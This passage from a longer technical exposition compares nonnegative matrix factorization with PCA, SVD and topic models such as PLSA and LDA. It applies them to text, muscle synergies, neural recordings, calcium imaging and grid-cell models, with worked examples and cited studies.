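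### Topics as probabilities

Hofmann, in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (1999), replaced the SVD with a model in which every document is a mixture of topics and every topic is a probability distribution over words:

P(w | d) = Σ_z P(z | d) · P(w | z)

The model produces each word of document d by drawing a topic z from the document's mixture and then a word w from that topic. The mixtures are the codes and the topics are the directions. Both are probability distributions, so their entries are nonnegative and each row of Z and of D sums to 1. A weight of 0.05 on "copper" means that one in twenty words drawn from the topic is "copper". LSA weights can't be read this way. Hofmann notes that LSA's approximation of the table can contain negative entries, so one can't simply rescale it into probabilities.

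Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA, also called PLSI) fits topics and mixtures to make the observed counts as probable as possible. It puts no restriction on the mixtures, so the number of parameters grows with the number of documents. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) keeps Hofmann's equation but assumes the mixtures come from a Dirichlet distribution. Depending on its settings, this distribution favors even mixtures or ones dominated by a few topics.

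### The link to NMF

Gaussier and Goutte showed in *Relation between PLSA and NMF and implications* (2005) that PLSA solves the NMF problem for one particular error, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ [Aᵢⱼ log(Aᵢⱼ / (ZD)ᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ + (ZD)ᵢⱼ]

Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the probability of the table when each count is an independent Poisson variable with mean (ZD)ᵢⱼ. Carbonetto, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits*, give a short proof of the equivalence, which turns any NMF solution into a topic model in two steps:

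1. Divide each direction by the sum of its entries, and multiply its codes by the same number. ZD stays the same, and the directions are now distributions over words.
2. Divide the codes of each document by their sum sᵢ. They are now a mixture, and sᵢ is the length that the factorization predicts for the document.

Independent Poisson counts follow a multinomial distribution once their total is known, and a topic model assumes exactly this distribution for the words of a document. With tᵢ for the actual length of document i, the two probabilities are therefore related by

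P_NMF(A) = P_topic(A) · Πᵢ Poisson(tᵢ; sᵢ)

The last factor depends only on the predicted lengths and is largest when every sᵢ equals tᵢ. The best NMF solution is therefore also the best topic model. For a document with "metal" four times, "lead" six times and "law" twice, the directions (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) get the codes 4 and 2. After the two steps, the topics are (½,½,0) and (0,½,½), the length is 12, and the mixture is (⅔,⅓).

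Because of this equivalence, we can learn little about sign constraints by comparing NMF with LDA. Both methods have these constraints and differ in their error measures, assumptions about mixtures, and algorithms.

### Words with several senses

In their 1999 paper, Lee and Seung also counted how often each of 15,276 words appeared in each of 30,991 Grolier encyclopedia articles. They factored the table with 200 directions, using the Kullback–Leibler error. The highest-weighted words in a direction were mostly related. In one direction they included "court", "constitutional" and "justice", and in another "president", "senate" and "congress". Other directions were about flowers or diseases. The article on the United States Constitution had large codes on the court and president directions and none on flowers or diseases.

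The word "lead" had high weight in two directions, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "rules" and "law". In the three-word example, NMF likewise puts "lead" in both directions. The SVD gives "lead" its largest weight in the shared component and zero in the contrast, so no list of top words would show that it has two senses. Lee and Seung argued that PCA components of text are hard to interpret, but they did not report running PCA on the encyclopedia.

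A topic model can also estimate which sense of a word a document uses, since the probability that topic z produced word w in document d is proportional to P(z | d) · P(w | z). In the 12-word document above, each "lead" comes from the metal topic with probability ⅔. Hofmann fitted 128 topics to 1,568 abstracts about clustering and found "segment" in a topic about images and in one about speech. In an abstract on medical images, the model assigned the word to the image topic with probability 0.951. In one on speaker identification, the speech topic had probability 0.867 and the image topic 0.025. Because the table contains no word order, all occurrences of a word within a document get the same probabilities, so the model can't distinguish the two senses of "lead" in a document that uses both.

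### Anchor words

Finding the most probable topic model is NP-hard even with two topics. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming separability, the condition from the previous section. Applied to words, it requires every topic to have an anchor word, which has probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. "Soccer" might be an anchor word for sports. An article about sports need not contain it, but any article that does must be partly about sports.

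They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm then recovers the topics to within an error ε. The main term in the number of documents it needs is, up to a constant factor,

log d · a⁴k⁶ / (ε²p⁶γ²N)

Here d is the size of the vocabulary, k is the number of topics and N is the number of words per document. a measures the imbalance between the most and least common topics, and γ is smaller when the topics' mixtures are harder to tell apart. Vocabulary size has little effect on the requirement, but halving p multiplies it by 64.

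The algorithm takes pairs of words from the same document and computes, for each word i, the distribution of the other word in pairs that contain i. If i is an anchor, this distribution depends on a single topic. For any other word, it is an average of the anchors' distributions, weighted by the probability of each topic given that word. The anchors' distributions are therefore the corners of a region that contains the distributions of all other words.

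Suppose half the documents in a collection are about metals, with the topic (½,½,0), and half are about rules, with the topic (0,½,½). If one word is "metal", the other has the distribution (½,½,0), and if one word is "law", the other has (0,½,½). If one word is "lead", the other has (¼,½,¼), the average of those two distributions, so "lead" belongs to each topic with probability ½. Bayes' rule then recovers the topics from these probabilities.

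The original algorithm computed the weights by inverting a matrix, which made it sensitive to noise and could produce negative probabilities. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) replaced the inversion with a search for nonnegative weights that sum to 1. On synthetic documents modeled on *New York Times* articles, the original did poorly unless it had unlimited, noiseless data. The constrained version did about as well as Gibbs sampling, a standard way of fitting LDA by repeated random draws, and ran at least ten times faster. The constraint probably explains only part of the improvement, since the new version also uses the co-occurrences of all words, while the original used only co-occurrences with the anchors.

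### Whether topics have anchors

*Learning Topic Models* describes separability as mild and usually true of real data, because it holds in topic matrices that others had fitted to various collections. Tests of the practical algorithm were less favorable to this view. Arora and colleagues fitted 100 topics to real documents with a standard method, then generated new documents from those topics. Even with unlimited data, the inversion algorithm didn't recover the topics exactly. When they gave every topic an artificial anchor word, its error fell to zero and that of the constrained versions came close to zero, so the fitted topics had lacked perfect anchors. *Learning Topic Models: Identifiability and Finite-Sample Analysis* (2021) describes separability as easy to violate, because related topics tend to share their keywords.

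Even when every topic has an anchor word, the word counts may not be enough to identify the anchors. Suppose every document mixes the topics (½,½,0) and (0,½,½), with at least a quarter of each. The topics (⅜,½,⅛) and (⅛,½,⅜) fit all the documents equally well, so likelihood can't distinguish the two pairs. But the second pair has no anchors, because "metal" and "law" occur in both topics. An anchor-word algorithm returns the first pair because it assumes that anchors exist, while a Dirichlet distribution that favors documents with one dominant topic would pull the solution toward the second.

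Recent work uses anchors more cautiously. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) imposes them as a constraint on the solution instead of assuming that the true topics have them. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) replaces them with a milder condition for identifiability. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) also uses them to help choose the number of topics and name each one.

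### Asking people to find the intruder

Until 2009, papers on topic models mostly reported how well a model predicted unseen documents and then printed a few good-looking topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested the topics on people. In its word intrusion task, a subject sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth has low probability in that topic but high probability in another. Among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people pick "apple" at once. If a topic has no common theme, they have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

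A second task tested the codes by showing subjects a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics and asking them to pick the topic that didn't belong. Three were the document's most probable topics, and the fourth was chosen at random from its improbable ones.

They fitted PLSA, LDA and the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight paid workers did each task. CTM usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for PLSA. But its topics did worst in the word intrusion task, and across all the models, agreement with people tended to fall as likelihood rose. For one LDA topic containing "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican",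 seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words.

Some of CTM's disadvantage may come from the test, because when topics are correlated, the intruder can come from a related topic and fit in well. That doesn't explain why models with more topics also tended to give better predictions but less recognizable themes. All three models have nonnegative topics and mixtures, so nonnegativity doesn't guarantee interpretable topics. A better fit doesn't guarantee them either, so interpretability still has to be checked by asking people.

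### SVD, NMF and LDA on the same articles

Chang and colleagues didn't include LSA. Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics*, ran SVD, NMF and LDA on 92,600 *New York Times* articles with 35,836 different words, and scored the topics automatically. A coherence score measures how often the ten top words of a topic occur together. Their UMass score adds up, over pairs of top words,

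log((D(v,w) + ε) / D(w))

where D counts the articles that contain the given word or words. Their UCI score instead compares how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia with what chance would predict. Earlier studies had found that both agree well with human judgments.

With ε = 1, NMF and LDA had similar average scores, and SVD was consistently lower. The value of ε strongly affects the scores of word pairs that never occur together. If w is in 200 articles, such a pair scores −5.3 with ε = 1 and −32.9 with ε = 10⁻¹². With ε = 10⁻¹², SVD scored far below the others, and NMF got steadily worse as the number of topics grew. The best tenth of NMF's topics still matched LDA's, so NMF seems to have found about 100 good topics and then added poor ones.

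For each method, the table shows some of the top words from components that Stevens and colleagues list as examples of high and low quality.

| Method | Listed as | Some of the top words | UCI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | high | wine, bottle, grapes, winery, pinot | 1.30 |
| NMF | high | embryonic, cloned, stem, research, cells | 1.46 |
| SVD | high | fund, investors, weapons, stock, movie | −1.88 |
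| LDA | low | rate, percent, 3-month, funds, robot | −12.32 |
| NMF | low | fruiting, currants, branches, fence, espalier | −12.59 |
| SVD | low | p.m., system, political, school, yesterday | −7.02 |

The SVD component mixes investors, weapons and movies, as one would expect from a contrast, which can put several unrelated subjects on the same side. The test was somewhat unfair to SVD because it used only the highest-weighted words, ignoring the negative end of each component. But reading both ends would not have separated the weapons from the movies. The NMF topic with currants and espaliers is recognizably about gardening, and its low score may be due more to the rarity of its words than to a lack of theme.

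SVD did better when the components were used together. On 353 word pairs that people had rated for relatedness, SVD's similarities matched the ratings best. On another 65 pairs, SVD and LDA both beat NMF. Stevens and colleagues also trained decision trees to predict the newspaper section of 57,696 articles from the articles' codes, and SVD was slightly but significantly more accurate than NMF and LDA. For all three methods, the most coherent topics weren't the most useful for this task.

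The word similarities fit the earlier point that the subspace is enough for comparisons, even if no single direction is readable. The decision tree results need another explanation, because trees split on one code at a time and so depend on the directions. A contrast may be convenient for them because a threshold at zero on (1,0,−1) separates documents mostly about metals from documents mostly about rules, while the topics (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) would require comparing two codes.

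As with the faces, SVD and NMF differed in orthogonality as well as signs. NMF also minimized squared error on reweighted counts, so it wasn't the version equivalent to PLSA. The reweighting gives more influence to words concentrated in a few articles, which may have helped produce NMF's narrow leftover topics.

### Repeated topics and unstable runs

Topic models also produce artifacts, much like the copies of the swimmer's torso in the limb directions. A word that makes up the same share of every document has to appear with that share in every topic, because the mixtures sum to 1. The usual remedy is to delete such words beforehand. Lee and Seung removed the 430 most common words from the encyclopedia, so their clean word lists are due partly to that step and partly to NMF.

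Topics can also repeat or merge. On real articles, the topics of the practical anchor-word algorithm were more coherent than those from Gibbs sampling, but fewer of their top words were unique to one topic. Coherence scores each topic separately, so a model could score well by finding the same good topic many times. The algorithm also merged "file", "sport", "internet" and "Los Angeles" into one topic, whereas the nearest topic from Gibbs sampling was about the web.

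One reason different runs may give different topics is that the algorithm stops too early. The standard procedure for fitting PLSA, expectation–maximization, is nearly the same as Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates for the Kullback–Leibler error. Carbonetto and colleagues found that expectation–maximization sometimes got stuck far from any local optimum, and that switching to a faster NMF algorithm then led to very different topics with a much better fit.

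A better algorithm doesn't help when several sets of topics fit equally well. In *Note on Algorithm Differences Between Nonnegative Matrix Factorization And Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing*, Zhang, Ding and Tang started NMF and PLSA from the same values and found that they could reach different solutions, because PLSA normalizes its factors at every step. The two solutions still always had the same error, and they left the reason as an open problem.

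## Muscle and neural recordings: the artifacts of PCA and NMF

Physiologists sometimes have an answer to check a decomposition against. They can simulate muscle activity from known patterns, stimulate the brain and record which muscles respond, or mix signals from light sources they control. With topics extracted from a newspaper, people can judge whether a topic makes sense, but they have no true topics to compare it with.

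### Muscle synergies

A synergy is a group of muscles that the nervous system activates together in fixed proportions. If a few synergies produce all the movements in a recording, a table of muscle activity with one row per moment and one column per muscle should factor into a few directions, which are the synergies, and codes, which give the strength of each synergy at each moment. Neither the directions nor the codes should be negative, because a muscle can't be less than inactive. The voltages that electrodes record from a muscle swing above and below zero, so researchers take absolute values and smooth the result before factoring.

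*Matrix factorization algorithms for the identification of muscle synergies* (Tresch, Cheung and d'Avella, 2006) tested which methods could recover known synergies from nonnegative data generated with them. The data contained either noise of constant size or noise that grew with the signal, which is closer to real muscle activity.

| Method | Negative values allowed? | Directions perpendicular? | Recovery of the known synergies |
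|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | yes | yes | generally the worst |
| Factor analysis with varimax rotation | yes | no | about as good as ICA and NMF |
| ICA | yes | no | very good with constant noise, worse with signal-dependent noise or correlated codes |
| NMF | no | no | good on most kinds of data |
| ICA within the PCA subspace | yes | no | among the two best |
| Probabilistic ICA with nonnegativity | no | no | among the two best |

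PCA's components must be orthogonal, so it can't return synergies that share a muscle, even from data without noise, just as it couldn't return the overlapping parts in the three-neuron example. For the synergies (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), the closest SVD direction, (1,2,1), is 30° away from each.

Factor analysis also allows negative values. It gives each muscle its own noise level, and the varimax rotation then favors directions with a few large entries and many small ones, without keeping them perpendicular. It did about as well as NMF, so most of PCA's disadvantage can't have come from allowing negative values. The success of ICA within the PCA subspace is even stronger evidence, because it shows that PCA had found a suitable subspace and that a method with no sign constraint could find good directions inside it.

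ICA's weakness is that it assumes the codes are independent. A movement may activate two synergies at the same time, which makes their codes correlated. NMF doesn't assume independence, which may be why it was more consistent across the simulations.

On real recordings, the five best methods found very similar synergies. Tresch and colleagues took this as evidence that the synergies were not artifacts of any one algorithm. The agreement is good evidence for that, but it doesn't rule out artifacts common to all the methods, since the methods all used the same processed recordings and assumed that fixed patterns add up.

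A shared limitation is that the results depend on which muscles are recorded. *The number and choice of muscles impact the results* describes a computer model of the arm with 30 muscles pushing in 1,000 directions. NMF on all 30 muscles gave four synergies. Synergies from random subsets of five muscles had an average similarity to these four of only 0.57, which rose above 0.8 with more than ten muscles. *Evaluation of Matrix Factorisation Approaches for Muscle Synergy Extraction* (2018) also reports better estimates with more electrodes, and when each synergy contains few muscles. NMF did best among the methods compared there, as long as there were more electrodes than synergies.

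### Waves from data without waves

Muscle signals are smooth after filtering, and many neural signals are smooth to begin with, which causes a different problem for PCA. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smoothness, or shifts in time or space, can produce components that look like sine waves when the data contain no oscillation.

To see why, suppose each row of A is one recording and each column is one time point, so each direction is a time course. PCA's directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, whose entry Cₛₜ is the covariance between times s and t across recordings. If the same kinds of events are equally likely at any time, the covariance depends only on the gap between the two times, Cₛₜ = c(s − t). C is then a Toeplitz matrix, meaning its values are constant along each diagonal.

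Suppose for simplicity that time wraps around, so that the first moment follows the last. Take a wave e^(iωt) that completes a whole number of cycles in the window, and multiply it by C:

Σₜ c(s − t) e^(iωt) = e^(iωs) · Σᵤ c(u) e^(−iωu)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector for any c. The number, Σᵤ c(u) cos(ωu), is the variance the wave explains. In smooth data, c falls off slowly with the gap, so this sum is largest for slow waves, and they are the first components in PCA.

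Real recordings don't wrap around, so their covariance matrix has edges and the eigenvectors are only approximately waves. Each eigenvector typically has about half a cycle more than the one before. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123) gives the Toeplitz argument for paths through many dimensions. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for grids whose statistics are the same everywhere, with eigenvalues that come from the Fourier transform of the data.

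Four time points are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose four recordings contain the same short burst at different times, (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,0,1). PCA subtracts the mean, ½ at every time point, and fits the rest exactly with two directions:

- (1,0,−1,0), one cycle of a cosine
- (0,1,0,−1), one cycle of a sine

The codes of the four recordings are (½,½), (−½,½), (−½,−½) and (½,−½), which go once around the origin. Every recording contains a single burst, but someone who saw only the components would report a rhythm whose phase advances from one recording to the next.

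NMF can't return waves here. But these rows are the four images of the two-limbed figure with two columns swapped, so the four bursts and the four separate time points again fit equally well. Neither answer shows one burst with a variable delay. For such data, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) suggests convolutional models, which can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

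The same thing happens in larger examples. Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a sequence of 50 random levels, and PCA turned them into sines and cosines. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) describes a real case in which the third and fourth components looked like sine waves when the recordings were averaged before PCA. The paper attributes this to small time offsets between the underlying signals and uses a different version of the analysis instead.

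A principal component can explain a large share of the variance and still be an artifact. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* that, for a long random walk in very many dimensions, component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore explains 61 percent and the second 15 percent, although every step is random. *The purposeful drunkard* warns against misreading the same artifact in plots that follow a transformer's activations from layer to layer.

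### Telling a rhythm from an artifact

Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. Held-out recordings are as smooth as the ones used for fitting, so the same waves describe them well.

The pattern across components is more informative. Phantom oscillations tend to have one frequency per component, with the lower frequencies explaining more variance. A real rhythm of ten cycles per second would stand out above slower frequencies, and it should also be visible in the individual recordings. Another test is to double the length of the window, which stretches a phantom wave to match but doesn't change the period of a real rhythm. One can also run PCA on equally smooth artificial data that contain no rhythm, and see whether similar components appear.

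*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses the one-frequency signature to check a neural network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. In its leading components, the vectors for different numbers of protons form a helix. A helix needs two components with the same frequency, which distinguishes it from this artifact, though the two look similar. The study also tested how moving the representation along these components changed the network's predictions. Moving it along the axis of the helix shifted the predictions up or down without changing their relative values. In a later layer, one rapidly alternating component closely matched the pairing term of nuclear physics, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. A periodic PCA component is therefore not necessarily an artifact.

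The hardest cases come from the motor cortex, where Churchland and colleagues reported that the activity of many neurons rotates while a monkey reaches. They used jPCA, which searches the leading principal components for planes in which the activity rotates. If the rows of the burst example are treated as successive moments and its columns as neurons, the neurons fire in a fixed order and the codes rotate. The rotation correctly describes that sequence, but it doesn't show that the neurons form an oscillator.

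Churchland and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested their result by swapping neurons' activity between conditions. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes what followed. Michaels and colleagues found that these shuffles couldn't rule out trivial rotations, and proposed a shuffle that preserved the covariance between neurons. Later researchers argued that the earlier shuffles destroyed too much of the data, and a more elaborate control supported the original finding. Lebedev and colleagues interpreted the rotations as waves of activity traveling through the population.

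Rotations can also be tested by whether they predict behavior, which avoids the argument over shuffles. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, identified a rotation in the brain activity of resting mice, then gave the mice a cue at random times. The phase of the rotation when the cue arrived predicted whether a mouse would pull a lever. Smoothness alone would not explain this, because the rotation was identified at rest without using the lever pulls.

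### Cells in a calcium movie

In calcium imaging, neurons contain a molecule that grows brighter when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. The microscope records a movie, stored in A with one row per frame and one column per pixel. A direction is a cell's footprint (the pixels it lights up), and the code is its trace (its brightness over time). Outlining cells isn't enough to separate their signals where they overlap. *maskNMF* explains that factorization allows several cells to contribute to the same pixel.

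Each PCA component can mix several cells. *Review on data analysis methods for mesoscale neural imaging in vivo* reports that ICA isolated single cells better than PCA, and that NMF did better than ICA on noisy data. NMF's sign constraint has a physical basis here, because a cell can't emit negative light or fire a negative number of spikes.

Constrained NMF uses both facts. It adds a background B to the factorization,

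A ≈ ZD + B

and requires footprints that are nonnegative, small and confined to one place. In the simplest version, calcium decays by a constant factor γ from one frame to the next unless the cell fires. For one cell with trace z, the spiking activity at frame t is therefore

sₜ = zₜ − γzₜ₋₁ ≥ 0

This is stricter than requiring the trace to be nonnegative. With γ = 0.9, a trace at 10 can't fall below 9 in the next frame, so a sudden drop to 5 must come from something else. The method also favors traces with few spikes. According to *Multi-scale approaches for high-speed imaging and analysis of large neural populations*, the constraints on shape and spiking give significantly better estimates than plain NMF, which only requires the factors to be nonnegative.

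The background is light from everything other than the cells of interest, including the tissue above and below them and the dense mesh of fibers between them, called neuropil. Consider two cells with the footprints (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) in a three-pixel image. During one frame both are silent, but the background brightens every pixel by 1. If the model includes only the two cells, the best fit to (1,1,1) assigns ⅔ to each. Both traces then contain an event that never happened, and the cells appear to fire together. With a third direction (1,1,1) for the background, the fit is exact and both cells' codes are zero.

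A single background pattern may not be enough for movies from a microendoscope, a thin lens inserted into the brain of a moving animal. The lens collects a lot of light from outside the focal plane, which fluctuates differently across the image. *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals* introduces CNMF-E, a version of constrained NMF for such movies, which predicts the background at each pixel from a ring of pixels far enough away to lie outside the cell. According to *Dopamine neuron activity encodes the length of upcoming contralateral movement sequences*, the algorithm makes a first estimate of the cells, subtracts them to estimate the background, and then updates the cells with the background held fixed. It repeats the last two steps. On simulated movies and mouse recordings, CNMF-E recovered cell signals better than ICA and the earlier constrained NMF. Both NMF methods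 have sign constraints, so the gain over the earlier one came from the treatment of the background.

In *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Bao, Redington and colleagues (2022) instead subtract the background first to remove the false events it causes. They then use NMF only to remove false events that come from neighboring cells.

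### Suppression and baselines

NMF can't represent a decrease as a pattern of its own. Suppose two muscles have the resting activity (2,1), and a command from the brain relaxes the first by 1 and excites the second by 2, giving (1,3). A method that allows negative directions can describe the command as (−1,2). NMF might use the directions (2,1) and (0,1):

(1,3) = ½ · (2,1) + 2½ · (0,1)

The new component describes only the excitation of the second muscle. The relaxation appears as a halving of the resting component, which wrongly suggests that the command also reduced the second muscle's resting activity.

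If the resting level is known, one can subtract it and then use sign splitting. The command becomes (0,2,1,0), where the first two entries are increases and the last two are decreases, so a single nonnegative direction can contain both effects. Semi-NMF would also work on the subtracted data.

Calcium imaging has a similar blind spot. A cell that fires steadily adds constant light, which the background term can absorb. If the cell then pauses, its trace would have to fall below zero, so the pause ends up in the background or the reconstruction error. The study of dopamine neurons notes that CNMF-E finds only cells that are active during the recording. The study then converts the traces to z-scores, which brings back negative values, but a negative z-score only means that a cell was dimmer than its session average, and it can't recover a pause that the factorization has lost.

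A baseline can make NMF's solution ambiguous even when no activity falls below it. Steady muscle tone is present in every row, like the swimmer's torso, so NMF can distribute it among several synergies without changing the error. *Effects of Spinal Transection and Locomotor Speed on Muscle Synergies* uses a common remedy. For each muscle of a walking cat, the researchers set a threshold, typically two standard deviations above the average activity between bursts, and subtracted everything below it before running NMF. This removes the tone and produces many zeros, which narrows the range of possible solutions. It can also remove real but weak activity, so the threshold may partly explain why some synergies contain few muscles.

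### How many components

Researchers also have to guess the number of components. In simulations by Tresch and colleagues, most of the usual criteria for choosing this number failed when noise grew with the signal. Likelihood ratios from factor analysis sometimes gave the right number, and the team's own ad hoc procedure gave it more often.

Muscle researchers often choose the number of synergies by the share of variation explained. *Effects of Hemispheric Stroke Localization on the Reorganization of Arm Movements* applies two rules, the smallest number of synergies that explains more than 90 percent of the variation and the point after which the curve of variation explained becomes nearly straight, and takes the higher number when they disagree. Neither rule tests whether the synergies are real. The arm simulation also showed that when few muscles are recorded, a given number of synergies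 seems to explain more of the variation than it does for the full set. A 90 percent rule can then select too few synergies because of where the electrodes were, even if the brain's control of the arm is no simpler.

Even with the number of synergies fixed, the starting values can affect which synergies NMF finds, so random starts add some uncertainty. *Evaluating upper limb impairments in multiple sclerosis* repeats each factorization 50 times and keeps the one that explains the most variation. Soomro, Conforto and colleagues compare random starts with SVD-based and sparse ones.

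### Tests against known sources

*Demixing fluorescence time traces transmitted by multimode fibers* tests NMF on light sources with known activity. An optical fiber scrambles the light, so the sources produce complicated, overlapping patterns at the other end. In two experiments, the researchers added a rapidly fluctuating source to imitate neuropil, and simple NMF still recovered more than 20 of the 26 sources. This is strong evidence that NMF can separate overlapping signals when light adds up. It is weaker evidence about baselines, because the researchers set the resting brightness of every simulated neuron to zero.

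In muscle research, the closest equivalent is to stimulate the brain directly. *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* reports such a test in two monkeys, with 15 and 19 recorded muscles. The researchers stimulated 33 sites in the motor cortex of one monkey and 13 in the other, then ran NMF separately on the evoked muscle activity and on muscle activity during grasping. More often than chance would predict, the synergy that stimulation evoked most strongly at a site was also the one that nearby neurons encoded most strongly during grasping. The synergies are therefore more than a convenient summary of the recordings. But without a similar test of factor analysis or ICA, the result can't be credited to nonnegativity.

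A signed method can also give readable components if it drops PCA's rule of maximum variance, as work on firing rates shows. Firing rates can't be negative, but researchers often subtract each neuron's average, which makes some values negative and rules out NMF. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) describes a method by Zimnik, An and colleagues that allows both signs and looks for components that are active only part of the time. Unlike NMF, it can give a negative weight to a neuron that fires less while a component is active, so the same component can include both excitation and the suppression that accompanies it.

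## Models of firing rates: how nonnegativity shapes a learned code

In the cases so far, an analyst imposed the sign constraint on existing data. The system that produces the data can be under a similar constraint, because firing rates can't be negative and many connections between brain areas can only excite. If a network learns under such constraints, single neurons may come to represent single variables. An analyst could then read the variables from individual neurons without factoring the activations.

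### Grid cells from place cells

Mammals have neurons that track where the animal is. A place cell, in the hippocampus, typically fires when the animal is in one spot of an enclosure. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice. Each spot has six nearest neighbors, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal.

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) asked whether a simple learning rule could produce grid cells from place cell inputs (*Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*). In their simulation, an animal wandered through a square box covered by 625 place cells, and one output neuron received a weighted sum of their activity. The rule strengthened the weights of inputs that were active at the same time as the output. Such a rule converges to the first principal component of the inputs. If the activation matrix has one row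 per moment and one column per place cell, the weights are a PCA direction and the output is its code.

When they drew the weights as a map of the box, they saw a square-like periodic pattern. Real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are mostly excitatory, so they then set every negative weight to zero during learning, and the pattern became hexagonal. Computing PCA and nonnegative PCA directly gave the same two patterns. Over about 1,500 runs, the average score for hexagonal symmetry was 0.27 with PCA and 1.13 with nonnegative PCA, and the average score for square symmetry was 0.89 with PCA and 0.10 with nonnegative PCA. Only the sign rule differed between the two versions, so this comparison isolates its effect better than most. The rule applied to the directions and let the codes be negative, the reverse of semi-NMF.

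The periodicity arises even without a sign constraint. All positions in the box are statistically alike, so PCA returns waves, as it does with phantom oscillations. Here, though, the network itself performs the PCA, so the waves are a prediction about its code.

### Why the pattern is hexagonal

Dordek and colleagues explained the hexagons by writing the map of weights as a sum of waves. Let J(k) be the amount of wave k in the map, with the squares of all J(k) adding up to 1, and let r(k) be the strength of the place cells' response to that wave. The variance of the output is then

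Σₖ |J(k)|² |r(k)|²

The place cells in this version have a positive center and a negative surround (a difference of two Gaussians), so r(k) is largest at one wavelength and zero for a constant map. PCA puts all the weight on the waves closest to that wavelength. In a square box, these waves come in groups related by the symmetries of the square, and mixing them produces square-looking patterns.

A nonnegative map can't consist of waves alone, because every wave dips below zero. It also needs a constant that lifts its lowest point to zero, and this constant uses up squared weight without adding variance. The best map therefore has shallow troughs. For cosines of the best wavelength, the simplest patterns compare as follows:

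| Pattern | Smallest constant that makes it nonnegative | Share of squared weight in the waves |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes (one cosine) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Squares (two cosines at 90°) | 2 | 1/5 |
| Hexagons (three cosines at 120°) | 3/2 | 2/5 |

The hexagonal pattern is a sum of three cosines. Their crests all coincide at some points, where the sum reaches 3, but their troughs never all coincide, and the sum never falls below −3/2. Adding a constant of 3/2 is therefore enough to make the pattern nonnegative, while its negative would need a constant of 3. PCA can't use this difference because it treats a pattern and its negative as equivalent.

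Adding shorter waves improves the patterns further. Dordek and colleagues found a hexagonal map with a share of 0.512 and proved that squares and stripes can't exceed 0.5, so the advantage is narrow. The calculation assumes a very large box and place cells that respond to almost a single wavelength, but their simulations produced hexagons without these assumptions.

The network produced hexagons only when its inputs had a mean of zero. Plain Gaussian bumps, which respond most strongly to a constant map, produced none. The model also falls short of real grid cells in some respects. For example, it yields at most two grid spacings, while rats have at least five.

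### Trained networks and path integration

In path integration, an animal updates its estimate of where it is from its own movements. Sorscher and colleagues extended the explanation of hexagonal grids to recurrent networks trained on this task. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as evidence that nonnegativity helps produce hexagonal grids instead of square ones. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) replicated the hexagonal grid cells in a network trained to predict the activity of 512 place cells.

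Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied in 2022 that such results depend on other design choices. The shape of the place cells is an obvious candidate, since a difference of Gaussians supplies both the preferred wavelength and the zero mean that Dordek and colleagues needed. The task also seems to matter less than the early work suggested. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* obtained hexagonal cells from a static network that did no path integration, and *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between grid cells and path integration in early trained models as weak. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), efficient coding alone produces hexagons, and path integration aligns the axes of different cells. The criticism therefore does not rule out the effect of the sign constraint, but limits it to suitable inputs.

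### One variable per neuron

Whittington and colleagues proposed a more general role for nonnegativity. They consider neurons whose activities z are a linear function of some variables e plus a constant, z = Me + b. The activities can't be negative, and the network minimizes its energy, the average of ‖z‖². The total variance of the activities is fixed so that the network can't minimize energy by setting them all to zero. They proved that if the variables are independent and have the same symmetric range and the same variance, each neuron in any minimum-energy code depends on at most one variable.

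Take two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a variance of ⅓. One code gives each variable its own neuron:

z₁ = e₁ + 1 and z₂ = e₂ + 1

Each neuron needs the constant 1 to stay nonnegative, so its average squared activity is 1 + ⅓, and the total is 8/3. A second code rotates the first by 45 degrees:

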